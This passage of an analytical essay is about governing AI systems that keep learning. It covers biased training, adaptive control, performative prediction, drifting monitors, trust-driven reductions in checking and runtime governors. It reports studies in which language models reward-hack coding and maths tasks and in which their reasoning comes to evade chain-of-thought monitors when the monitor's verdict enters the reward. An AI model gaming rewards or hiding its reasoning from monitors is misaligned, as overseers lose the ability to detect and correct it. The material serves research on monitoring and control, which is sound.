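Here L is a loss aligned with the true objective, and η is again the learning rate. They assume that L is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ and so has a single lowest point θ*. They also assume that its gradient changes no faster than a rate β, that η is small enough for unbiased training to converge, and that the bias settles at a nonzero constant b.

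Under these assumptions, once the bias has settled, the biased learner trains exactly as if its loss were L(θ) + b·θ. This loss is also strongly convex, so training converges to its minimum, θ∞. The gradient of the true loss L at θ∞ is −b, which is not zero, so θ∞ differs from θ*. The worked example has L = θ²/2, η = 0.1 and b = −1.

Under the same assumptions, the final error lies between |b|/β and |b|/γ, so a slight bias does limited harm when the loss curves steeply. Zhang and colleagues claim only that wrong but stable states exist, and they note that the losses of deep networks are typically not convex. To test whether the pattern occurs outside the minimal model, they introduced known biases into three kinds of learning.

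#### Reinforcement learning

They trained a simulated one-legged hopper for a million steps on its true reward, then subtracted 1 from every reward for up to another million steps. Averaged over five seeds, the true return fell from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250, a drop of 30 to 42 per cent. Training continued without numerical breakdown.

The standard hopper earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Subtracting a constant from the reward cancels that bonus, so it can change which actions look worthwhile, although the paper describes the shift as leaving the sign of the *advantage* unchanged (the advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average). Losing the bonus is a likely reason for the drop, and it makes the experiment a fair example of a wrong objective.

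A second test reversed the sign of each advantage with probability p. At p = 0.3, the hopper's performance changed little or inconsistently, and a simulated walker improved slightly. At p = 0.7, both had lost 98 per cent of their return after a million steps. Averaging explains most of this. Random reversal multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, which is 0.4 when p is 0.3 and −0.4 when p is 0.7. On average, training therefore still steers the learner towards better actions at p = 0.3, but towards worse ones at p = 0.7. At p = 0.5 the signal averages to zero, and the large losses there (84 per cent for the hopper after a million steps) look more like the effect of noise than of a wrong target.

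These runs only loosely support the claim about stability. The experimenters checked that the policy kept updating and that training did not diverge, but they say this does not establish convergence.

#### Supervised learning

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. After the network had made 30 passes through clean data, the experimenters added a faint 4 × 4 patch to one corner of every automobile picture in the training set and left the labels correct. The network could now recognise automobiles by the patch, and its training loss continued to fall. After 20 more passes, its accuracy on automobiles without the patch had dropped by about 28 percentage points, to 62 per cent.

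Other faults did much less damage. When the experimenters randomly changed half of the automobile labels, accuracy remained between 92 and 94 per cent. When they made the changes depend on the network's own predictions, to reinforce its mistakes, average accuracy ended between 23 and 50 per cent, with very large differences between seeds. The training loss rose briefly when this bias began, and a monitor could have detected the rise. This suggests that a bias present from the start is harder to detect than one that arrives later.

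A small experiment with chest X-rays shows that held-out data may not help either. The experimenters selected images so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. The network reached 97.9 per cent accuracy on validation images selected in the same way, about as high as one would hope for if it had learned to recognise the disease. Its accuracy was only 39.6 per cent on test images that reversed the pairing. The test used only 53 images, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

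#### Language models

In the third set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on school-level maths problems. For questions that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, they multiplied the correct answer by 1.25 and added a line of working to match. They left the answers to all other questions correct.

| Training steps with wrong answers | Training loss | Accuracy on affected questions | Accuracy on other questions |
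|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

In a second version, the model's own answers helped determine whether it would next train on the true or the false solution to each question. After 1,700 steps, its accuracy on the affected questions was 13.4 per cent, and the loss had fallen from 0.246 to 0.022.

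The model learned what the experimenters taught it, so the fall in accuracy is unsurprising. The circularity argument depends on whether an internal monitor could have distinguished this training from training on correct answers. The falling loss suggests that a monitor of loss alone could not. But the experimenters report no equally long run on correct answers, so their results cannot show how closely the two loss curves would match, or whether some other internal signal would distinguish the two runs.

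### Two worlds with the same observations

Another experiment in *Stable but Wrong* provides the missing comparison. A program searched a five-dimensional space for the point with the highest value, as an automated laboratory might search for a material. It fitted a statistical model to its observations and used the model to choose where to look next. The space contained a broad, easily found region A, with a peak of about 0.7, and a narrow, remote region B, with a peak of 1.0. After 332 observations, the model ranked the area around A above the area around B, although their true average values were about 0.67 and 0.73, respectively.

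For each run, the experimenters constructed a twin with the same 332 locations and observations, but with a true landscape in which A really was better. A model fitted to identical data has identical internal signals, so the total variation distance between each run and its twin is zero. Any rule that used only the search record would treat the two alike and be wrong about one of them.

The experimenters then added new observations. Ten true observations at random locations did not change the ranking in any of the 19 runs. True observations from around B changed it in 13 runs after one, in 16 after two, and in all 19 after five. A single observation at the exact centre of B changed it in every run. None of these additions overturned the correct ranking in a twin. The random observations were equally accurate, but they probably fell where the two worlds looked alike, because B occupies so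 little of the space.

The same contrast appeared in the automobile experiment. Before correction, adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5 per cent of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. Retraining the network with 50 extra examples, some of which showed the patch on things that were not automobiles, reduced the share of changed predictions by 23.4 percentage points. Retraining with the same pictures without the patch reduced it by only 8.7 points. The examples that included the patch gave the larger reduction for all five seeds, and the reported p-value of 0.031 is the smallest that a one-sided test of this kind can give with five seeds.

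Both corrections relied on knowing the error in advance. The experimenters told the program which two regions to compare, and they had chosen the 19 search runs because the model's ranking was wrong in them. They state that the experiments offer no general method for discovering unknown errors. The twins therefore show that learning can reach an untrustworthy state with matching measurements, but not how often it does so by itself.

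### Feedback loops that work

Feedback is not always harmful. In another of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network relabelled the training examples it was least certain about after every pass. After 50 passes, relabelling had affected a cumulative 70 per cent of the data, yet accuracy on automobiles was still about 92 per cent.

Adaptive control offers a much stronger case against the circularity argument. An adaptive controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while operating it, and uses the estimates to choose its actions. Those actions affect the data it uses for later estimates, which makes the process circular. Control theorists nevertheless proved in the late 1970s that several such controllers were stable, so circularity alone does not make assurance impossible.

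The proofs assume that the designer knows certain facts about the machine. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) lists the main ones: an upper limit on the complexity of the machine's dynamics, and the machine's relative degree, which measures how indirectly the control input acts on the output. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar list for controllers that work in discrete steps, and adds the direction of the machine's response.

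The estimates themselves become correct only under a further assumption, that the inputs vary enough to reveal the machine's properties. This condition is called *persistent excitation*. For example, a draughty room with a strong heater and a well-insulated room with a weak one can both stay at 20 degrees under constant power, so steady readings are not enough to tell them apart. Varying the power reveals the difference, because the draughty room with the strong heater warms and cools faster. In a simulation in *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022), a controller's estimates converged on the machine's parameters when it was required to keep its inputs varied. Without this requirement, the estimates improved only during brief disturbances around steps 200 and 400.

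Adaptive control makes the same distinction between stability and correctness as *Stable but Wrong*. A controller can keep a room at the right temperature even if its model of the heater is wrong. Theorists can guarantee correct estimates because they assume that the machine belongs to a known class and that the inputs vary enough for different machines in that class to give different readings. These assumptions rule out cases in which a wrong estimate fits the readings as well as the correct one.

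Rohrs and colleagues showed what can happen when the machine lies outside the class. They simulated a controller designed for a machine with one internal state, but gave the machine two more states that reacted and died away quickly. They also added a small, regular disturbance to the output. While the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation around its target, one of the controller's parameters drifted until the whole system became unstable.

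The cause lay in the way the controller updated its parameters. It accumulated the product of the output error e(t) and an internal signal w(t). If e(t) = a sin(ωt + φ) and w(t) = b + c sin(ωt), the two oscillate at the same frequency ω, and their product has a constant part:

average of w(t) · e(t) = ½ · a · c · cos φ

The controller kept adding this constant, so the parameter grew in proportion to time. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, and the delay was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output. A monitor that measured only the output would have reported a settled system for most of the run, but one that tracked the parameter could have detected the drift. The simulation shows that one reassuring measurement can mislead, but not that every internal measurement would.

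In 1983, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) were milder in the journal version, which has the same title. They accepted that sufficiently varied inputs may overcome some of the problems, but warned that such inputs are not a complete solution. They recommended adaptive control only with safety nets, such as a switch to a backup controller already known to be stable.

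In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström proposed monitoring how informative the inputs are. If they vary too little, the controller should either add variation or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". This governor checks whether the data could have shown the estimates to be wrong, whereas the trust designs infer from calm behaviour that the estimates are right.

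Later researchers repaired many of the proofs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) divides the repairs into those that add a correction to the update rule and those that require persistent excitation. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) modifies the update rule with a projection algorithm, which keeps parameters inside preset limits. It proves that all signals stay bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. The guarantee holds for any reference input, so it doesn't require persistent excitation. But it covers only bounded behaviour, not correct estimates, and applies only to a stated class of machines. More generally, unmodelled dynamics and constraints lead to guarantees that are no longer global, according to *Connections Between Adaptive Control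 and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019).

### When retraining converges

Machine learning has its own theory of a learner that changes the data it learns from. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions *performative* and study what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results.

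Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The theorem uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how much the data can respond to the model. If the parameters change by 1 unit, D(θ) moves by at most ε, measured by the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
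- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, as in the biased-learner model. A high value means that the loss favours one set of parameters sharply.

A change of 1 unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ, which moves the best parameters by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1 (that is, ε < γ/β), each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single resting point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point by a factor of about 1,000.

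Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

When applied to governors, this theorem is a serious objection to any claim that feedback must lead to runaway error. It shows that a feedback loop can settle if it is weak enough, and it gives the threshold. But its conditions are demanding. It requires strongly convex losses, which deep networks generally do not have, and it assumes that the data depend only on the model in use, not on earlier events. A shop robot whose joints wear out would break that last assumption.

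### Why a self-consistent answer may be wrong

The resting point in the theorem is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model does better on the data this model produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare such points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model. Another model might still do better on the data it would itself produce. The model with the lowest loss on its own data is called *performatively optimal*.

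Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX for heads, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X is 1, which is the true probability. Its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 0.833, which is higher than the resulting true probability of 0.767. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183, because its predictions make the coin more predictable.

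Stable and optimal models are close together when the loop is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between their parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But it is harder to confirm that a model is optimal than that it is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a stability check needs only the data that the present model produces, whereas an optimality check has to consider the data that every other model would produce.

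A trust governor can create an echo chamber of its own. Suppose a low trust score leads the shop to ban the arm from handling glass. The arm then produces no new evidence about its handling of glass, so its score for glass may stay low however much it has improved. The ban can be consistent with all the available data even if the arm is now good enough to handle glass.

More basically, a model can converge and still be wrong. Stability and optimality are both defined by a loss computed from recorded outcomes, and the theorem does not require those records to be accurate. In the biased-feedback example, the data do not react to the learner, so ε is 0 and the convergence condition holds by the widest possible margin. The stable and optimal models are the same, and both answer 1 although the truth is 0.

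### The version that survives

A governor can succeed even if the learner can influence its measurements, as adaptive controllers and weakly performative predictors do when their assumptions hold. The circularity argument still shows that a governor cannot guarantee low rates of both errors unless something keeps trustworthy and untrustworthy states distinguishable in its measurements, and that those measurements alone cannot establish that this condition holds.

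The two-point bound quantifies the condition. To keep both error rates at or below e, the measurements from every untrustworthy state that the learner can reach must lie at a total variation distance of at least 1 − 2e from those of every trustworthy state. If each error rate is limited to 5 per cent, the distance must be at least 0.9. This requirement covers states that the learner may reach after months of further training, as well as those that engineers tested before deployment.

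Suppose a faulty sensor records some of the shop robot's broken bottles as successful jobs. The arm learns to predict the false record, its prediction errors stabilize, and its trust score rises. Stable prediction errors can support a guarantee only if the designers have independent grounds for ruling out this kind of fault or can show that it would leave a distinct trace in the errors. Otherwise, the governor needs a different measurement, such as a count of the broken bottles.

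## How fixed and adaptive monitors lose accuracy

The shop robot's monitor must compare each reading with a standard, and its designers must decide whether that standard can change. A fixed standard describes the arm as it was when engineers last collected data, so it goes out of date as the arm learns. If the monitor instead recalculates the standard from recent behaviour, the standard keeps up with the arm, but a slow decline can shift it too, so that the monitor classes the worse behaviour as normal.

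Fixed monitors typically lose accuracy because their reference data become outdated, and adaptive monitors because their baseline moves. Both kinds can also lose accuracy because training changes how much the measured signal reveals, or because people and programs check less as trust grows. These causes need different repairs, since fresh reference data will not help if the signal has lost its information, and a better signal will not help if nobody checks it.

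### Reference data that go out of date

Suppose that when engineers set up the monitor, the arm averages 20 seconds per job, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the recent average is more than 3 standard deviations from 20 seconds. After some months the arm learns a quicker grip and finishes in 13 seconds without breaking more bottles, so the alarm sounds all the time. If a supplier then switches to thinner glass, the arm may break more bottles at the same speed, and engineers couldn't tell from the alarm because it would already be sounding.

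An alarm that did not go off when work got faster would avoid the first problem, but only because everyone knows that fast, careful work is good. For many internal signals, nobody knows whether a rise or a fall is bad. Output entropy, for example, can fall in both good and bad training.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, call this kind of ageing "calibration decay" and argue that software agents can drift quickly. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42 per cent and drift began after a median of 73 interactions. If real agents drift at that speed, reference data could be out of date within a working day.

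A reference can also be wrong from the start because the monitor is used under different conditions from those it was tested in. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write short programs. They rewarded programs that passed one visible test and used hidden tests to find those that passed it without solving the problem, which is a form of *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the intended task). One of their monitors was a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output). The probe had an AUROC of 0.775 on stored examples, well above the chance level of 0.5.

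During training, however, the software applied the probe to a later point in the text than the offline test had. The readings were close to zero from the first recorded step, and in all three runs the model ended up hacking in 95 to 97 per cent of its outputs. The offline score was accurate for the earlier point, but the software never took readings there during training, so the failure was not due to drift.

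### A baseline that moves with the learner

The obvious remedy for old reference data is to keep updating them. A common method is an exponential average, like the one that meta-trust keeps:

m(t) = 0.95 · m(t−1) + 0.05 · x(t)

Here x(t) is the reading at step t, m(t) is the baseline, and 0.05 is the weight of new data. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the baseline, where the standard deviation is that of a single job. Each reading averages many jobs, so its noise is negligible.

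Now let the arm's behaviour drift steadily by 0.1 standard deviations per step. At every step the gap between reading and baseline first widens by 0.1, and then the update closes 5 per cent of it. The gap L stops growing when these effects balance:

L = 0.95 · (L + 0.1), so L = 19 × 0.1 = 1.9

The baseline lags the behaviour by 19 steps of drift, or 1.9 standard deviations. This is below the alarm threshold of 3, so the alarm never sounds. After 1,000 steps, the behaviour has moved 100 standard deviations from where it began. A fixed baseline would have triggered the alarm after about 30 steps, but it would also have done so for a harmless change of the same size and direction.

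Slower updating narrows this blind spot but makes the monitor slower to adapt to legitimate change. The table compares three weights at the same threshold of 3. The last column assumes behaviour jumps once by 5 standard deviations for a harmless reason, such as a new shelf layout, and then stays at the new level.

| Weight of new data | Fastest steady drift that never causes an alarm | First alarm at a drift of 0.1 per step | False alarms after a harmless jump of 5 |
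|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.158 per step | Never | 9 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.030 per step | Step 36 | 50 steps |
| 0 (fixed) | None | About step 30 | Until someone resets the baseline |

At a weight of 0.01, the monitor detects the example drift almost as fast as a fixed monitor does. But at any weight above zero, it will never detect a drift that is slow enough, and a learner with a small learning rate is likely to produce slow drift.

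Noise can help reveal drift, but it helps less when the drift is slow. If each reading came from a single job, with noise of one standard deviation, the drift of 0.1 per step would push about 13 per cent of readings over the threshold, and an operator who counted alarms would notice. A drift of 0.02 per step would be much harder to spot, because it would trigger the alarm on about 0.3 per cent of steps, compared with 0.1 per cent when nothing is changing. Over 1,000 steps, that slower drift would still move behaviour by 20 standard deviations.

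Both China Mobile designs use moving references. Meta-trust uses a running average, and the Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework uses the 50 most recent updates. Neither uses the threshold in this example, so the example's figures do not apply to them. But neither design retains its starting point, so neither could be used to measure how far the learner had moved from it.

One fix is to keep the original baseline alongside the moving one. The monitor can use the moving baseline to detect sudden changes, and the distance between the two baselines measures the accumulated drift. Someone still has to decide whether that drift is an improvement, which requires information about results.

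### When training changes the measured signal

Updating the reference assumes that the signal still carries information about the property of interest. Training can undermine that assumption, and the best evidence comes from language models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags suspicious cases, which the operator can block, replace or review. It points out that the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

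Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put an upper limit on what such a monitor can achieve. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property to detect, for example whether the answer is a hack. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

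The *mutual information* I measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it falls to 0.005 (in natural units), even an ideal monitor gains at most 10 percentage points. The learner's policy produces Z, so training can lower this limit even if the monitor doesn't change.

#### Four ways of setting the reward

Anwar and colleagues trained small open models on three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In a programming task, the grader ran only two of the three tests. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and was rewarded if the result compiled, regardless of its meaning. A separate language model read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the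 answer would exploit the flaw.

They compared four rewards. The first was the flawed task reward alone. The second added a bonus whenever the monitor judged the reasoning innocent. The third also rewarded reasoning that made the model's own answer easier to predict than the reasoning from its other attempts did, as a way of raising mutual information. The fourth replaced this last term with a reward for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict, which requires knowing the truth. Gemma-4-12B, tested on the Lean task with the first three, gave these results, averaged over three seeds:

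| Reward | Monitor accuracy, start to end | Hacking rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73.5% to 17.1% | 5.6% to 83.2% |
| Task and monitor | 68.0% to 1.9% | 5.6% to 97.6% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 65.2% to 51.4% | 4.8% to 18.4% |

Accuracy fell by 56 percentage points in the first row, although the monitor had no influence on the reward. But accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on the monitor. At these hacking rates, a monitor that caught 5 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of other outputs throughout would score about 74 per cent at the start and 17 per cent at the end. The monitor therefore became far less useful, but its ability to recognise hacks did not necessarily decline. It may have been poor from the beginning, when hacks were too rare for this to matter.

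The final figures for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics task are easier to interpret, because nearly every output was a hack both with the task reward alone and with the monitor's verdict added to the reward. The monitor's accuracy was 31.9 per cent with the task reward alone and 6.4 per cent with its verdict added. Given the hacking rates, it must have caught about 31 per cent of hacks with the task reward alone and no more than 7 per cent with its verdict added. On the programming task, the corresponding figures were at least 92 per cent and at most 40 per cent. Rewarding the learner for a favourable verdict clearly made the verdict less reliable. With the task reward alone, the monitor's reliability depended on the task.

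On the Lean task, Qwen's coding model hacked 98.4 per cent of the time with the task and monitor rewards alone, and 25.8 per cent with the mutual-information reward added. This reduction is a more convincing benefit than the monitor's accuracy, which was 51.2 per cent with the added reward. A monitor that classified every answer as innocent would have scored 74 per cent. Anwar and colleagues say that their method does not eliminate the problem.

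#### A flawed reward without a monitor

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked more closely at training in which no monitor affects the reward. They trained three open models on each of three tasks, once with the correct reward and once with a faulty one that favoured something else. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty training rewarded only responses that exceeded it. The versions trained with the faulty reward hacked in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for those trained with the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks.

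These figures come from the end of training, so they show that accuracy was low but can't show whether it fell. But they indicate that a better monitor may not be enough. Replacing an older monitoring model with a much newer one raised the two combined accuracy scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and didn't increase detections in the task where models had to compare two answers. We would expect this from the information limit when the reasoning contains little information about the hack.

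Yan and Hewitt's remedy changes the learner's training instead. They used a language model to infer from the training record what behaviour the reward actually reinforced, then trained again from the beginning with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 per cent, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, most of all in the comparison task. The remedy requires a complete second training run, which an operator could hardly repeat each time a robot in service learned something new.

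#### What a low reading can mean

Zhou and Tao's remaining monitors show that a reassuring reading may reveal little once it has been used as a training target. Two of them estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, on the theory that a model settles early when it hacks. Both had passed the offline test, with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732. Zhou and Tao then trained three models with each monitor, subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the monitor's readings.

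All six models finished with a median reading of zero, compared with 1 for a model trained without a monitor. Their hacking rates ranged from 9 to 94 per cent, and each monitor had runs with high and low rates that differed only in the random seed. With one monitor, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average reading. A governor that approved every model with a median of zero would have approved all six, which is the kind of overlap that the two-point bound penalises. Three runs per monitor are too few to say which monitor works better, but one pair of runs with the same median and very different hacking rates is enough to show that the median did not identify the outcome, which only the hidden tests revealed.

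#### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

These results support the rule that the learner should not be trained on the monitor's verdict. Zhou and Tao cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. The mathematics and programming results indicate that this rule removes the strongest pressure, but Yan and Hewitt's 18 per cent result shows that the monitor may still not be useful.

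The separation between the monitor and the reward is easy to break by accident. During some training of recent OpenAI models, automated graders that helped set the reward had access to the models' reasoning when they should not have. OpenAI investigated and argued that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis, but the episode shows that an operator needs a way to verify that the two are separate.

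Other evidence suggests that ordinary training does less harm than the experiments imply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales "does not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability", and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. These findings are compatible with the experiments, because the experimenters built large flaws into the reward and trained until most outputs exploited them, whereas a developer tries to remove such flaws. An average over many tasks can still hide a decline on a few. OpenAI has released much of its test suite and added results for four models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, to the models' published documentation, so outsiders can compare successive models. That comparison tests for degradation more directly than any single score does.

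### Checking less as trust grows

A monitor can keep its accuracy and still miss a fault if the governor consults it less often. Checks take time and money, so it is reasonable to check a learner with a good record less often. Sato's Progressive Trust draft allows fewer human confirmations of an agent's actions when the agent has a good record.

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured the same tendency in language models. Three copies of a model played a series of escape games with a scripted partner. An agent could pay a coin to check a puzzle that someone else had solved, and it died if it proposed a wrong password. But if nobody proposed a password, the game eliminated an agent at random, so endless checking was dangerous too. Chen measured trust as how much less a model checked than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

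With a partner who was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Its checks rose again to 2.5 when the partner gave wrong answers in two games after three reliable ones. The timing of failures mattered as much as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its later checks at the partner's puzzle after two failures in a row at the start of the series, but only 24 per cent after two failures far apart.

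The renewed checking is encouraging, but it depended on the failure having an effect the agents could notice, such as conflicting answers or a death. A fault with no visible effect would give them no reason to resume checking. The samples are also small, with five to ten runs per condition.

If a governor checks a random 1 per cent of actions and one check is enough to reveal a fault, a new fault runs for about 100 actions on average before the governor finds it, with a 1 in 20 chance of running for about 300 or more. But if the faulty arm breaks something in only 30 of 100 jobs, the governor first catches a breakage after about 333 jobs on average, and that single breakage would not distinguish the arm from a sound one that breaks something in 5 of 100. If agents drifted as fast as in the simulation that Marín and Chaudhary cite, the median agent would have begun to decline before its first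 check.

#### How many checks are enough

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a game between users and developers. In one strategy, users check every round until the developer has behaved safely for a set number of rounds, and then check only occasionally. With 100 rounds, a threshold of 10 and a later checking rate of 5 per cent, this takes about 14 or 15 checks instead of 100. In the long run, users in the model either reject unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems, or widely adopt safe ones. Wide adoption of safe systems requires that penalties for unsafe behaviour exceed the extra cost of safety, and that checks cost little enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally.

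This supports a minimum rate of checks, but the model leaves out the case that matters for a learner, in which a developer is safe until trust has formed and then becomes unsafe. Each developer in the model stays either safe or unsafe for a whole series of rounds, so a user who begins by checking discovers an unsafe developer at once.

A rough calculation shows how trust interacts with the checking rate in that case. Let k be the cost of a check, h the harm from each faulty action, λ the chance that a fault begins at any given action, and p the share of actions checked. If faults are rare and a check always finds them, the average cost per action is about pk + λh/p, which is lowest when:

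p = √(λh/k)

Suppose a fault begins once in 10,000 actions and each faulty action does harm equivalent to the effort of four checks. The best checking rate is then 2 per cent, and a fault lasts about 50 actions on average. If the governor infers from a long clean record that faults are 100 times rarer, it will check only 0.2 per cent of actions, and a fault will last about 500. A fixed minimum rate of 1 per cent would keep the average to at most 100 actions, however high trust rose. The governor must set that minimum using estimates of the fault rate λ and the harm h that do not come from the trust score. It must also pick at random which actions to check, so that the learner cannot influence the choice.

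More checking is not always better. In Chen's games, the model that never learned to trust its partner lost every scenario in which the partner failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This result depends on the rules of the game, but a shop that inspected every job by hand would also gain little from a robot.

### Runtime governors that adapt

Several recent proposals try to govern agents whose behaviour changes after deployment. Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate allows an action only if an estimate of the agent's capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by a safety margin. The risk estimate is the sum of three terms, covering drift in behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, and sequences of actions that look harmless individually. RiskGate measures drift by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which quantifies how far the distribution of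 recent actions departs from a reference distribution.

Its main protection against gradual loosening is a rule that the automatic controller may tighten limits or stop the agent, but never relax them. An attacker therefore cannot make the controller restore permissions. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted move, which follows directly from its always being allowed to stop the agent. They only hypothesize the stronger claim that the agent can stay within safe limits without being stopped, which requires tightening to outpace drift.

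The rule protects the limits but not the evidence used to estimate risk. If the reference for measuring drift moved with the agent, estimated risk would stay low and nothing would prompt the controller to tighten the limits. The penalties RiskGate uses to learn its alarm thresholds are also puzzling. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed violations, yet they set the penalty at 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed anomaly, which would favour the opposite. They leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so it is unknown how the rule or the threshold learning would perform.

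Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, avoid learned baselines. In their "Policies on Paths" framework, a component outside the agent applies written rules to the whole sequence of actions so far. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be acceptable, but a rule can assign a high probability of violation to an external email sent after the database read. Drift in the agent's behavior does not change these rules, but they can become outdated if the agent acquires abilities that their author did not foresee. Kaptein and colleagues note that agents able to write code can create new tools for themselves. They present no implementation or experiments, and list risk calibration among the open problems.

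A third approach updates the reference but takes it from outside the learner's training. In *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), every part of a neural network may keep changing, including its structure, but all changes take place in a working copy. The system puts the copy into service only if it scores strictly better than the current version on the most recent part of a stream of labelled examples kept out of training. The reference therefore follows changes in the world, but the learner's own drift does not alter it.

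Xie claims that the version in service never adopts a change that scored worse on the evidence available at the time. The version in service can still get worse, because a slightly inferior copy can win by luck on a small sample, and the current version can lose accuracy while no better one is available. The design also assumes that the operator is honest, though possibly careless. An internal signal, the network's check on its own variation, was the best predictor of error on new tasks. Simple interventions based on it did not meet the targets set in advance, so an informative signal is not necessarily a good basis for control.

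For the shop robot, held-out examples would be a much better reference than the arm's recent prediction errors, as long as someone labels them by counting broken bottles. If the labels came from the faulty sensor that records breakages as successes, the version of the arm that best matched the sensor's mistakes would score highest.

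## Whether a governor can vouch for itself

Counting broken bottles by hand costs money, and it would be cheaper if the governor could establish its own reliability. It might do this by using its track record, by proving that its reasoning is correct, or by getting the learner to report truthfully what it knows.

### Checking a gauge against itself

In 1986 the philosopher William Alston used the term *epistemically circular* for arguments that defend a source of belief with premises from that same source. His main example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, was sense perception. Someone could try to show that perception is reliable by collecting many perceptual beliefs and counting how many are true, but checking them requires more perception. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises.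 But anyone who had to keep defending the premises would eventually have to assume the conclusion.

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler case in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, although she has never checked whether the gauge works. One morning she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full (which she believes because of the gauge).
3. So the gauge is right this time.

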